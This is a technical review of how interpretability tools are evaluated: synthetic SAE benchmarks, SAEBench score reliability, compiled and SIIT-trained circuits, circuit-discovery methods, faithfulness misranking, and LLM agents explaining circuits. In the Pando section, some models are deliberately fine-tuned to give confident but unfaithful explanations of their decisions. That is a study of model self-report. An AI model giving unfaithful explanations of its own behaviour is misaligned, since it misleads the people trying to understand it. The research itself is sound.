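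Part of the explanation is that, with the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8 percent of features produce about 55 percent of all feature activations. An SAE that finds only those features can therefore reconstruct much of its input.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the same thing happened when all features were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the true features.

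A rough calculation shows how an SAE can reconstruct activations with the wrong directions. Given any vector in 100 dimensions and 3,200 random directions, the best-aligned direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with the vector, so subtracting its contribution removes 0.35², or about 12 percent, of the squared length. Repeating this 20 times leaves 0.88²⁰, or about 8 percent. A dictionary of random directions could therefore explain roughly 90 percent of the variance if the latents were well selected. An ordinary SAE encoder selects all its latents at once, which is less efficient, but it clearly doesn't need the true directions to explain 67 percent.

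Explained variance can still rank SAEs correctly even if its absolute value is misleading. Korznikov and colleagues also trained the four architectures on SynthSAEBench. With 20 active latents, the architectures ranked in the same order on reconstruction and recovery, with TopK first, followed by JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, by contrast, had found that Matryoshka recovered features best among the architectures they tested, which did not include TopK. The two teams used different training settings and measured recovery differently, so the ranking of architectures can depend on such choices even on the same synthetic features.

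TopK's success may also be limited to synthetic data. On real activations, TopK SAEs did not score clearly better than partly random versions, and Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's advantage was an artefact of the simplified setting. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the true features of a language model are unknown and TopK might still recover more of them without the available scores showing it.

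### Partly random autoencoders on real activations

To find out what those scores can detect, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B while holding one half of each SAE at or near its random starting values. They used three versions:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random dictionary directions throughout training.
- The soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
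- The frozen encoder keeps its random weights, so that training can change only the thresholds and the decoder.

The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three runs. Probing accuracy is measured with a probe that uses only the latent most relevant to a concept, such as the language of a text. The causal editing test copies latents from one word to another. For example, an edit might change the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan while leaving its answer for the language spoken there as French.

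| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

They also measured how interpretable the latents were. A language model described each latent from texts that activated it, and a second copy used the description to predict which other texts would activate it. The predictions' accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one.

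Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs. But they pick the best baseline for each score separately, and no single baseline does well on all of them. In one-sided tests across both models, trained SAEs were significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21 of 30, and on causal editing in 20 of 30.

The baselines are also only partly random, because training still shapes the other half of the SAE. This matters most for probing and interpretability, which depend only on when latents are active and so ignore the decoder. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, showed this by shuffling the dictionary directions of a trained SAE, which gave nearly every latent the wrong one. The probing score went from 0.858 to 0.857, and the interpretability score stayed at 0.790. An SAE with a frozen decoder can therefore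 do well on both tests because its encoder has learned something. The frozen encoder is a fairer baseline for these tests, and it did worse, with only about 30 percent of its latents scoring above 0.7 for interpretability.

The soft-frozen decoder also has room to learn. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's activations, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical similarity of about 0.02. So a soft-frozen latent that starts in a random direction can typically reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a real feature.

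The experiment shows that a good score is weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features. The clearest example is causal editing. In the deeper layer of Gemma-2-2B and in Llama-3-8B, every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.54, whether it was fully trained or partly random, so the test could hardly distinguish good SAEs from bad ones.

### Unseen combinations of concepts

Barin-Pacela and colleagues withheld some combinations of concepts from training to test what happens when familiar concepts appear in new combinations. Neither of the synthetic tests above covers this. In their simplest example, two of three concepts are active at a time. The training data pair the first concept with the second and the second with the third, and the test data pair the first with the third.

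The full experiments use between 50 and 10,000 concepts. The first concept appears only with concepts from the first half of the list during training, and only with concepts from the second half during testing. A classifier must predict whether the first concept's strength is above 0.5. The strength is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. A classifier that relied on the concepts that appeared with the first one in training would do well on familiar combinations and badly on new ones.

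They compared linear probes and SAEs with sparse coding, an older technique that has no encoder. For each activation h, it searches for the strengths z that minimise

½‖h − Dz‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |zₘ|)

An iterative algorithm called FISTA solves this separately for every sample, so the result doesn't depend on which combinations were common in training. The oracle version uses the true directions as the dictionary D. The learned version alternates between estimating the strengths with the current dictionary and improving the dictionary with the current strengths.

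The oracle reached about 97 percent accuracy on unseen combinations at every size, so the task is solvable, as the recovery bounds from compressed sensing suggest. With up to 500 concepts, sparse coding with a learned dictionary reached about 92 percent, compared with 83 percent for the linear probe. SAEs gave no consistent advantage over a probe on the raw activations. With more concepts, the learned dictionary got worse and sparse coding fell behind the probe.

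An SAE could fail because its dictionary is wrong or because its encoder picks the wrong latents. To separate the two, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. The correlation between estimated and true strengths improved little, staying at roughly 0.15 to 0.4, compared with 0.75 to 0.95 for sparse coding with its own learned dictionary. Since FISTA works almost perfectly with the true directions, most of the error must come from the directions the SAEs learned. TopK was again an exception on small problems. With 100 concepts, its directions had an average similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, but with 5,000 this advantage disappeared.

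The failures on large problems may be partly due to a shortage of data. The comparison across sizes used 5,000 training samples with 10 active concepts each, so when there were 10,000 concepts, each was active in only about five samples. In SynthSAEBench, even the rarest features were active around 100,000 times. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tried up to 100,000 samples, but only with 100 concepts. With more data, ReLU SAEs improved very little and JumpReLU SAEs got worse, while sparse coding recovered the strengths almost perfectly from 1,000 samples. These experiments don't show how much more data would help SAEs on large problems.

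They also compared the methods on eight text classification datasets. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

| Model | Sparse coding, learned dictionary | Linear probe on activations | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.38 | 92.21 | 92.21 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.79 | 95.62 | 94.63 |

Sparse coding beat the SAE on all eight datasets for Gemma-2-2B, and the linear probe on six. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that this order matches their controlled experiments, but it matches only the small ones. In the large ones sparse coding lost to the linear probe, and the dictionary for Gemma-2-2B was large, with 16,384 directions. The differences between sparse coding and the probe are also very small. More importantly, none of the datasets withholds combinations of concepts, so the main finding, that SAEs and probes fail on unseen combinations, remains untested on language models.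 Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that could test it.

### Which scores track the truth

Researchers usually use SAEBench, a collection of tests that don't require the true features, to compare SAEs on language models. Chanin checked some of its scores by building equivalent tests for SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known. He trained 35 SAEs of five architectures and calculated the rank correlation between each score and the SAEs' matched similarity.

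Two of the tests delete latents and measure the effect on probes. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a probe on data in which two concepts, such as a profession and a gender, always occur together. It then deletes the latents most associated with the unwanted concept and measures how much of the probe's bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes the latents that matter most for one class and measures how much more this damages the probe for that class than the probes for related classes.

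| Test | 10 latents deleted | 100 deleted | 500 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The relationship between SCR scores and the quality of an SAE's directions reverses as more latents are deleted, and with 500 deletions, SAEs with better directions tend to score worse. Even at the standard setting of 10 deletions, an artificial SAE with perfect directions and activations scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. TPP scores do not correlate with matched similarity at TPP's standard setting of 10.

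Chanin also tracked both scores while training four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. With 500 deletions, SCR fell during training, which agrees with the synthetic result. TPP agreed less well. With 500 deletions it also fell, although its correlation with matched similarity on synthetic data was 0.60 (its correlation with F1 was −0.49). With 10 deletions it rose, although its correlation with matched similarity on synthetic data was about zero. The synthetic results gave good reason to doubt both scores, but they did not predict in which settings TPP would go wrong.

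The results also depend on the design of the synthetic data. When Chanin changed how often features were active or how much their strengths varied, the correlation for SCR at its standard setting ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. Each variant had only five trained SAEs, so the individual correlations are imprecise.

Probing was the most reliable of the three tests. Chanin used simple labels, which indicate whether a single feature is active, and Boolean combinations of two or three features. Chanin included the combinations because a concept that people recognise may correspond to several features in a model. For example, "is the letter L" might be "is a capital L or is a lowercase l". The table gives the rank correlation with matched similarity for features common enough that the SAEs should have learned them.

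| Label | Probe uses 1 latent | 4 latents | 16 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single feature | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Boolean combination | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |

With one latent, single features are the better guide, which makes sense because an SAE with the right directions has no single latent for a combination of features. With 16 latents, the Boolean labels are much better because they still separate the SAEs. Almost every SAE then scores above 99 percent on single features, even though their matched similarity ranges from 0.56 to 0.79.

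The Boolean labels add only modest difficulty, however. Chanin's examples use AND and OR, such as "(a AND b) OR c". They are all linearly separable when the features are either on or off. This one is true exactly when a + b + 2c > 1.5. A linear probe on the right latents can therefore handle them. The same test would be misleading for "a XOR b", because a linear probe would score low even on perfectly recovered on-or-off latents for a and b.

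## Networks with circuits built in

Synthetic activations are enough to test an SAE, but testing circuit discovery requires a whole network with a known mechanism, because a circuit is a claim about how a network computes its output. Researchers have built such networks by compiling programs into weights or by training networks while forcing particular components to perform specific functions.

### Compiling a program into weights

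*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler for RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Some RASP operations change each position in a sequence separately, as an MLP does. Others select certain positions and average a value over them, as an attention head does.

One of their programs calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the input x, a, c, x, the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr compiles it in six steps:

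1. It draws a graph of the program. The first operation marks every "x" with a 1, and the second averages the marks over the current and earlier positions.
2. It lists the values that each variable can take.
3. It turns each operation into a block of a transformer. The marking becomes an MLP and the averaging becomes an attention head.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers, in an order that respects the graph.
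5. It gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, perpendicular to all the others and reserved throughout the network.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

The finished network has 14 residual dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the running fraction.

A compiled network can compute very nonlinear functions. When an operation combines two variables that each take a fixed set of values, the MLP encodes every possible pair and looks up the output in a table. XOR would need four entries, one for each pair of inputs. But every intermediate variable can still be read perfectly from its own dimensions, so a linear probe or an SAE can recover it easily however nonlinear the program is.

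Training would be very unlikely to produce such a network. In *TracrBench*, a collection of 121 compiled programs, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) warn that Tracr's weights are sparser and simpler than any that gradient descent is likely to find. Most of their programs are also short, with 3 to 10 RASP functions.

Lindner and colleagues tried to make the networks more realistic by training a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions, while leaving all other weights fixed. The program for counting "x" still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A sorting program also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals. The compressed network stored a token's target position as a single number instead of using a separate dimension for each possible position, as the compiled network had. Even this limited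 training changed the mechanism, so the program no longer described exactly how the network worked.

Thurnherr and Scheurer still expect any method that works on trained transformers to work on those compiled by Tracr, so a failure there would count against the method. Lindner and colleagues are less sure of this.

### Training a network towards a chosen circuit

In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) train a more ordinary transformer to match a compiled network. Their benchmark contains 86 small transformers, of which 85 follow Tracr programs and one follows a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

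Before training, they choose which attention heads and MLPs of the new network will carry each variable of the program. They then apply three losses, using a base input and a source input drawn at random:

1. The interchange loss picks a variable of the program and makes the same interchange intervention on that variable and on the components assigned to it. It penalises any difference between the two outputs.
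2. The strictness loss picks a component with no assigned variable and replaces its activation with the one from the source input. The output should still be the correct answer for the base input, and the loss penalises any departure from that.
3. The behaviour loss runs the network normally on the base input and penalises wrong answers.

An earlier method by Geiger and colleagues, interchange intervention training, has no strictness loss. It never intervenes on components outside the circuit, so they can take part in the computation without penalty. Gupta and colleagues call their version, which adds this loss, strict interchange intervention training (SIIT).

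They evaluated 16 of the models in detail and later added most of the others. For the later models, they replaced about half the unassigned components at once instead of one at a time. This discourages backup behaviour, in which one component takes over when another stops working.

### Checking that the circuit is there

All 16 models passed two checks on new inputs. Interventions on the assigned components always gave the same output as the program, and interventions on single unassigned components almost never changed the answer. The unassigned component with the largest effect changed it 9 percent of the time. Networks trained without the strictness loss failed the second check because some of their unassigned components had large effects.

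The results depend on what replaces an activation. SIIT trains networks by replacing activations with ones from other inputs. The circuit also stands out when the replacement is a component's average activation, but not when it is zero. In a model that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, replacing the activations of a typical component outside the circuit with zeros changed 75 percent of the outputs.

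Replacing all the unassigned components at once, the operation that defines faithfulness, is a harder check. When they were replaced with their average activations, accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63 to 100 percent. On one of the two numerical tasks, computing the fraction of "x" tokens, none of the outputs stayed within 0.05 of the correct value. The unassigned components evidently still contribute something, even if it hardly varies between inputs. So a circuit that is correct by construction can still have low measured faithfulness.

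SIIT networks resemble normally trained ones more than Tracr's do. On one task, Gupta and colleagues measured how far the distribution of MLP weights in each was from that of a normally trained network. The KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, was 0.16 for the SIIT network and 6.87 for Tracr's compiled network.

Two differences from natural circuits remain. The first is how concentrated the mechanism is. In most of the 16 models, replacing any one component of the circuit changes nearly every answer. In GPT-2 small, replacing a component of the IOI circuit changed the answer 2.8 percent of the time on average, compared with 0.9 percent for components outside it, and some of those outside had larger effects than some inside. (These averages leave out the first MLP, which changes almost every answer but which Wang and colleagues did not study.)

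The second difference is size. The 84 program-based circuits that a later study annotated contain 1.94 components on average, and many of the tasks, such as squaring each number in a list, can be done one token at a time. Testing whether a method traces how components work together requires a circuit with more than one component.

### Three ways to search for a circuit

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC (automatic circuit discovery). It starts with the full network and works backwards from the output, testing one connection at a time. To test a connection, it replaces the signal with the one from a corrupted prompt, on which the behaviour doesn't occur. If D is the KL divergence between the outputs of the full model and those of the circuit, ACDC permanently removes a connection when

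D(without the connection) − D(with it) < τ

A higher threshold τ gives a smaller circuit. Every test requires a run of the model, and GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections.

Edge attribution patching (EAP), from Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, scores all connections with two forward passes and one backward pass. If e is a connection's normal signal, e′ the corrupted one and L a measure of performance, the score is

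(e′ − e) · ∂L/∂e

EAP scores each connection using gradient times input, with the corrupted signal as the baseline, and keeps the connections with the largest absolute scores. Like other gradient-times-input scores, these depend on the slope at one point.

EAP-IG replaces this slope with an average slope, as integrated gradients does. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) describes a version that runs the model several times, applying a slightly larger fraction of every replacement each time.

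A component with redundant inputs shows how the three methods differ. Suppose it outputs min(1, a + b), where a and b are both 1 on the normal prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Either input alone can keep the output at 1, so the output falls only if both change.

| Method | Connection a | Connection b |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing one connection at a time | no effect | no effect |
| ACDC, testing a first | removed | kept |
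| EAP | 0 | 0 |
| EAP-IG (absolute score) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

ACDC removes a because b is still there, and then has to keep b. If it tested b first, it would remove b and keep a. EAP finds neither connection, because the slope is zero when a + b = 2. EAP-IG gives both inputs a nonzero score, because the sum falls from 2 to 0 and the slope is 1 over the second half of that path. All the methods would find both connections on a component that simply added a and b.

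EAP's estimates can be poor on trained networks too. Syed and colleagues compared them with the measured effects of replacing each connection in a small model that completes Python documentation, and found an R² of only 0.27. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), EAP's circuit for a subject-verb agreement task was unfaithful at about 250 connections, while EAP-IG's was faithful. EAP had probably missed one crucial connection, from the input to the first MLP.

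### Rankings on built-in and pretrained circuits

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two Tracr networks. It did poorly on both when it replaced signals with those from corrupted inputs, but recovered the circuits perfectly at any threshold when it replaced them with zeros. Someone who tuned ACDC on these compiled networks would have chosen zeros, which gave misleading results on the SIIT networks.

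Gupta and colleagues ran five methods on their 16 main models and measured how well each separated the circuit's connections from the rest. The methods were ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and two versions of subnetwork probing, which trains an on-off mask over components or, in its edge version, over connections. The table compares ACDC with the other methods, and its middle column gives the probability that ACDC has the higher score when one picks a model at random for each method.

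| ACDC compared with | Probability of a higher score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| Edge subnetwork probing | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.10 |

EAP came last by a wide margin. On pretrained models, however, Syed and colleagues had found that EAP matched circuits identified by people better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. Those circuits are imperfect references, but the discrepancy may also come from the built-in networks. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the SIIT models had very small gradients, which hurt EAP in particular, possibly because they had trained the models until every intervention gave the right answer. They describe InterpBench as a worst-case test, meaning that a method that fails on it will also fail on large models. That inference is doubtful for EAP, since its failure may come from how they trained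 the networks.

A later experiment allows a direct comparison of larger built-in circuits with natural ones. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, ran four methods on ten of the largest InterpBench circuits and on four tasks in pretrained language models: IOI, Greater-Than (choosing a later year), Docstring (completing Python documentation) and Acronym. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the circuits gave the same answer as the full model or, for Greater-Than, a late enough year. The first column averages the ten InterpBench tasks.

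| Method | InterpBench | IOI | Greater-Than | Docstring | Acronym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 99.9 | 98.1 | 99.7 | 34.5 | 83.0 |
| Edge subnetwork probing | 98.2 | 85.6 | 99.8 | 37.2 | 33.1 |
| ACDC | 97.9 | 94.7 | 98.7 | 36.0 | 85.5 |
| EAP | 86.7 | 90.5 | 95.8 | 27.9 | 84.3 |

EAP-IG came first on all ten InterpBench tasks, whose circuits range from 72 to 587 connections, so its lead there did not depend on circuit size. EAP's low InterpBench average comes almost entirely from two tasks, where it scored 59 and 26 percent; it scored above 95 percent on the other eight. On the pretrained tasks, EAP-IG came first only on IOI. Edge subnetwork probing came first on two of those tasks and last on the other two, which could not have been predicted from its InterpBench average.

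### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

Geng and colleagues focused mainly on how researchers choose between circuits that a method has found. Researchers usually compare circuits by faithfulness, as does the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a set of tests on pretrained language models. But measuring faithfulness involves replacing everything outside a circuit, which changes the inputs to the components inside it, so those components no longer operate under their normal conditions. Geng and colleagues call this context distortion.

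They give each circuit two scores. Faithfulness, F, is the negative of the average KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's, on 100 validation prompts. Behaviour, Q, is the percentage of answers on 100 other prompts that match the full model's (or, for Greater-Than, that are late enough). When they measure Q, the replacement signals always come from other prompts, a procedure called resampling. When they measure F, they use resampling, averages or zeros. For two circuits of equal size, B and W, faithfulness misranks the pair if

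Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

To study the scores without a discovery method, they started from the known or published circuit for each task and swapped some of its connections for others outside it, which kept the circuit the same size. They replaced anywhere from one connection to 75 percent of them. For Acronym, they swapped whole attention heads. The table gives the lowest and highest misranking rates across tasks for pairs of edited circuits.

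| Replacement when measuring F | Four pretrained-model tasks | Ten InterpBench tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 4.4–7.8% | 0.7–16.3% |
| Averages | 6.2–24.7% | 1.1–21.6% |
| Zeros | 18.6–53.4% | 8.4–70.2% |

Ignoring ties, a score unrelated to Q would misrank about half of all pairs. Faithfulness with resampling therefore ranks circuits fairly well overall, while faithfulness with zeros sometimes does worse than chance. The low rates are partly due to easy pairs, in which one circuit is nearly intact and the other is mostly wrong. Among IOI circuits with a single swapped connection, faithfulness with resampling misranked 26 percent of pairs, compared with 6 percent of all IOI pairs.

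Most misrankings with resampling lowered Q only slightly, with a median loss of 1 percentage point on the pretrained tasks and about half a point on InterpBench. On a task like IOI, Q is computed from 100 prompts with three sets of replacement signals each, so one point is 3 answers out of 300, and some of these misrankings are probably sampling noise. The 333 of 2,879 misrankings on the pretrained tasks that lowered Q by at least 5 points are less likely to be noise. Misrankings also occurred with other measures of faithfulness, based on differences in the model's scores or probabilities for right and wrong answers.

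Geng and colleagues then compared circuits that the same discovery method had found from different sets of prompts. Researchers have to choose between circuits like these in practice. The rates below are for resampling.

| Method | Pretrained-model tasks | InterpBench tasks |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 2.5% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 8.4% |
| EAP | 15.9% | 7.2% |
| Edge subnetwork probing | 13.2% | 16.2% |

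InterpBench overstates how well every method except edge subnetwork probing performs here. It also ranks the methods in nearly the reverse order, with a Spearman's ρ of −0.8. A ceiling effect is probably part of the reason. Nearly all of EAP-IG's circuits on InterpBench had a Q of almost 100 percent, and tied pairs don't count as misranked. The average loss on the pretrained tasks was again small, between 0.9 and 2 points.

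A test of whether context distortion causes misranking used 100 misranked pairs of circuits from the discovery results. Each pair had a gap in Q of at least half a point and was ranked wrongly on both sets of prompts, which makes noise a less likely explanation. The test restored some of the full model's own signals outside the circuits and left the circuits unchanged. In 96 of the 100 pairs, some restoration gave the better circuit the higher faithfulness on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5 percent of the places where replaced signals entered a component was enough.

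This is good evidence that the replaced signals matter, but 96 percent overstates how much they explain. The search tried up to 50 random restorations per pair and counted as a success if any one of them worked. The largest restored about 80 percent of those places, which brings both circuits close to the full model. It would help to know how often the same search turns a correct ranking into a wrong one. Geng and colleagues present the restoration as a diagnosis, and note that the restored signals may contain information the circuit could not compute by itself.

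### What matching outputs can establish

Q is also measured under intervention. When F uses resampling, it makes the same kind of replacement as Q, so the altered context affects both, and a misranking is a disagreement between two ways of comparing outputs. F compares the whole output distribution and Q only the final answer, so a circuit can be closer on one and further away on the other. Geng and colleagues acknowledge this. When F uses averages or zeros instead, the comparison also assumes that resampling is the better standard.

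Low Q is evidence against a circuit, because a circuit that contains the mechanism should reproduce the model's answers. The known circuits in the ten InterpBench models have a Q between 97.3 and 100 percent, and Q generally falls as more of a circuit is replaced. High Q is much weaker evidence for a circuit. In one InterpBench task, the model returns the last element of a list and fills the rest with zeros. Edited circuits missing 75 percent of the correct connections still matched 90 percent of the model's answers on this task.

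EAP-IG's circuits had a higher average Q than the known circuit on nine of the ten InterpBench tasks, and tied with it on the tenth. Someone who chose circuits by Q would therefore often pick a different circuit from the one the network was trained to contain. Geng and colleagues say they establish a failure to rank circuits by behaviour, not a failure to identify the mechanism. Because InterpBench's circuits are known, it could be used to test whether a method identifies the mechanism, by checking whether faithfulness rises with the proportion of correct connections.

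Several circuits may preserve the same behaviour equally well. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, studied this in transformers trained on short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The most important attention heads of two trained networks overlapped heavily when they used a fixed rule to break ties between equally scored heads, but far less when they broke ties at random.

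They also compare proofs that need one rule, such as proving "p and q" from p and q, with proofs that combine several, such as proving "(p and q) or r". The circuits for the combined proofs included components that were in none of the circuits for the corresponding single-rule proofs, so a study of the single-rule proofs alone would have missed them. In a network with mostly zero weights, removing these components lowered accuracy on the combined proofs but had little effect on the single-rule ones.

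### Language-model agents as circuit explainers

Finding a circuit doesn't show what each component does. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can work this out. They labelled 163 components in 84 InterpBench circuits by tracing each component back to the program. They left out IOI because a model might have memorized the published answer.

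The HyVE agent receives the circuit and example inputs and outputs. It examines a component's activations, proposes what the component does, and codes an intervention to test that hypothesis. If the test fails, it tries another hypothesis, up to three in all. At the end, it describes every component and guesses the overall task. Two language models graded the descriptions as wrong (0), partly right (0.5) or right (1), and the lower grade counted.

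Khan and colleagues also applied the agent to a natural circuit of ten components that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. They used their own interventions to work out reference answers, and three people graded the descriptions. The table shows the three models they tested on both kinds of circuit. The last column converts the human grades to the same 0 to 1 scale.

| Model | Tasks identified, built-in circuits | Component descriptions, built-in circuits | Component descriptions, Llama circuit |
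|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 0.46 | 0.75 |

Gemini gave the best descriptions of the built-in circuits and by far the worst of the natural one, where seven of its ten were wrong. The other two models did better on the natural circuit than on the built-in ones. The absolute scores are hard to compare because one circuit with ten components is a small sample and the graders differed. The change in ranking is too large for grading alone to explain, though it could still be specific to this circuit.

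Some components of the Llama circuit carry signals that correlate with the answer but have little effect when replaced, because other components do the same job. Gemini often mistook these signals for causes. Built-in circuits mostly lack this difficulty. In InterpBench, the program assigns a role to every component the agent has to explain, and training pushes the network to use it. The benchmark will therefore seldom reveal that an agent skipped or misread the causal test.

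Another comparison by Khan and colleagues shows that a correct answer is weak evidence of the method used to reach it. They gave 31 of the built-in circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed sequence of steps. It identified the task as often as HyVE did with the same underlying model, about 77 percent of the time. But it intervened on the network in only 15 of the 31 cases, and in 4 it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network.

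## Language models fine-tuned to follow known rules

InterpBench's networks are small and each performs a single task, so a method's score on them may not carry over to a language model. As a compromise, researchers fine-tune a pretrained language model (train it a little further) until it follows a rule they chose. They know the rule but not which components carry it out, so they judge a tool by whether its output helps someone work out the rule.

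### Hidden decision trees

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B-instruct, a small chat model from Google, to answer yes or no to descriptions with ten fields. The three scenarios are buying a car, choosing a film, and judging whether a request to an AI system violates policy. Five fields take one of two values and five are whole numbers. In the car-buying scenario, the fields include brand, colour, year and price.

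Each copy follows its own randomly drawn decision tree, with a depth from 1 to 4. A tree of depth 1 contains a single test, such as whether the car's year is 2010 or earlier. A tree of depth d applies d tests in a row, each to a different field, and ends at one of 2ᵈ leaves labelled yes or no. Zhong and colleagues kept a copy only if it agreed with its tree on more than 95 percent of new descriptions.

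For each tool, an agent (GPT-5.1) receives ten descriptions with the model's answers and the tool's output on them. The agent writes down a rule, and GPT-4.1 applies it to 90 other descriptions. The tool's score is accuracy, the percentage of the model's answers that the rule predicts. Every agent gets the same ten examples, so none can gain by choosing better ones.

A tool can appear to read a model's internals when asking the model would have worked as well. To control for this, Zhong and colleagues trained a third of the models to follow their answer with a faithful explanation, a third to give only the answer, and a third to give a confident explanation based on a different tree with none of the same fields. One agent, prefill, begins the model's reply with its answer and the word "because", then reads the next ten tokens. On models trained to explain faithfully, prefill reached 81.8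 percent, more than any agent with an internal tool. On models trained to explain unfaithfully, it reached 73.1 percent, below the 75.0 percent of an agent that had only the ten examples.

They also prove a limit on what a tool can add. Let Y be the model's answer to a new description X, D the ten examples, V the explanation and W the tool's output. The tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most

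√(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where I is the information that W gives about Y beyond what D, V and X already give. A gain of 5 percentage points requires only 0.005 nats of information (a nat is about 1.4 bits), so the limit is useful mainly when the information is zero. A tool that only repeats what the examples reveal can't improve the best possible prediction.

It might still help an agent that reasons imperfectly. On models that give no explanation, the agent with only the examples averaged 75.0 percent. A simple program that sampled 200,000 decision trees and took a vote among those that fit the examples averaged 77.1 percent. The program had an advantage because it was written for rules that are trees, but it didn't use the model's internals, and it scored higher than every tool that did except the two based on gradients.

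### The logit lens and relevance patching

The logit lens takes the matrix U that turns a language model's final activations into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. It applies U to the activations hₗ of an earlier layer instead (usually after rescaling them):

logits at layer ℓ = U hₗ

If "BMW" gets a high score, researchers take this as a sign that the model is representing BMW at that point. Each score is a weighted sum of activations, so the logit lens amounts to a set of linear probes, one for every token in the vocabulary, with weights that weren't trained for probing. It can easily miss a concept that has no matching token, or one that an earlier layer stores along a different direction from the output layer.

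Relevance patching is a variant of attribution patching, which scores components with gradients. *RelP* (2025) replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, which has a separate rule for each kind of operation. One rule splits the credit equally between two multiplied signals. For the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), gradient times input gives each input a score of 1, while this rule gives each 1/2, so its scores add up to the output of 1.

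*RelP* compared relevance patching with attribution patching on 100 indirect object identification (IOI) prompts in eight language models, including Gemma-2-2B. Relevance patching gave closer estimates of the measured effects of replacing activations, and the improvement was largest for the residual stream and the MLPs.

Zhong and colleagues used gradients and relevance scores to rank the ten fields. Their gradient tool measures how sensitive the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits is to each token of the description, then adds up the results for the tokens in each field. The relevance tool does the same with relevance scores. The other internal tools were the logit lens, a list of vocabulary tokens that resemble the activations, a list of SAE features with descriptions, and a circuit tracer that produces a graph of such features and their effects on one another.

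### Accuracy by depth

The table shows the percentage of answers that each agent predicted for models trained without explanations, with its rank at that depth in brackets. Tied agents share the average of their ranks. There are 60 models at each depth.

| Extra information for the agent | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 96.6 (2.5) | 90.4 (1) | 70.9 (1) | 60.8 (1) |
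| Gradient | 96.6 (2.5) | 87.7 (2) | 68.5 (2) | 58.6 (2.5) |
| Prefill | 97.0 (1) | 87.1 (3) | 64.2 (7) | 57.3 (5) |
| None | 94.4 (6) | 83.9 (4) | 64.5 (6) | 57.2 (6.5) |
| Logit lens | 94.6 (5) | 82.8 (5) | 64.6 (5) | 56.6 (8) |
| SAE features | 94.1 (7) | 81.3 (6) | 65.9 (3) | 58.0 (4) |
| Similar tokens | 94.9 (4) | 81.1 (7) | 63.7 (8) | 58.6 (2.5) |
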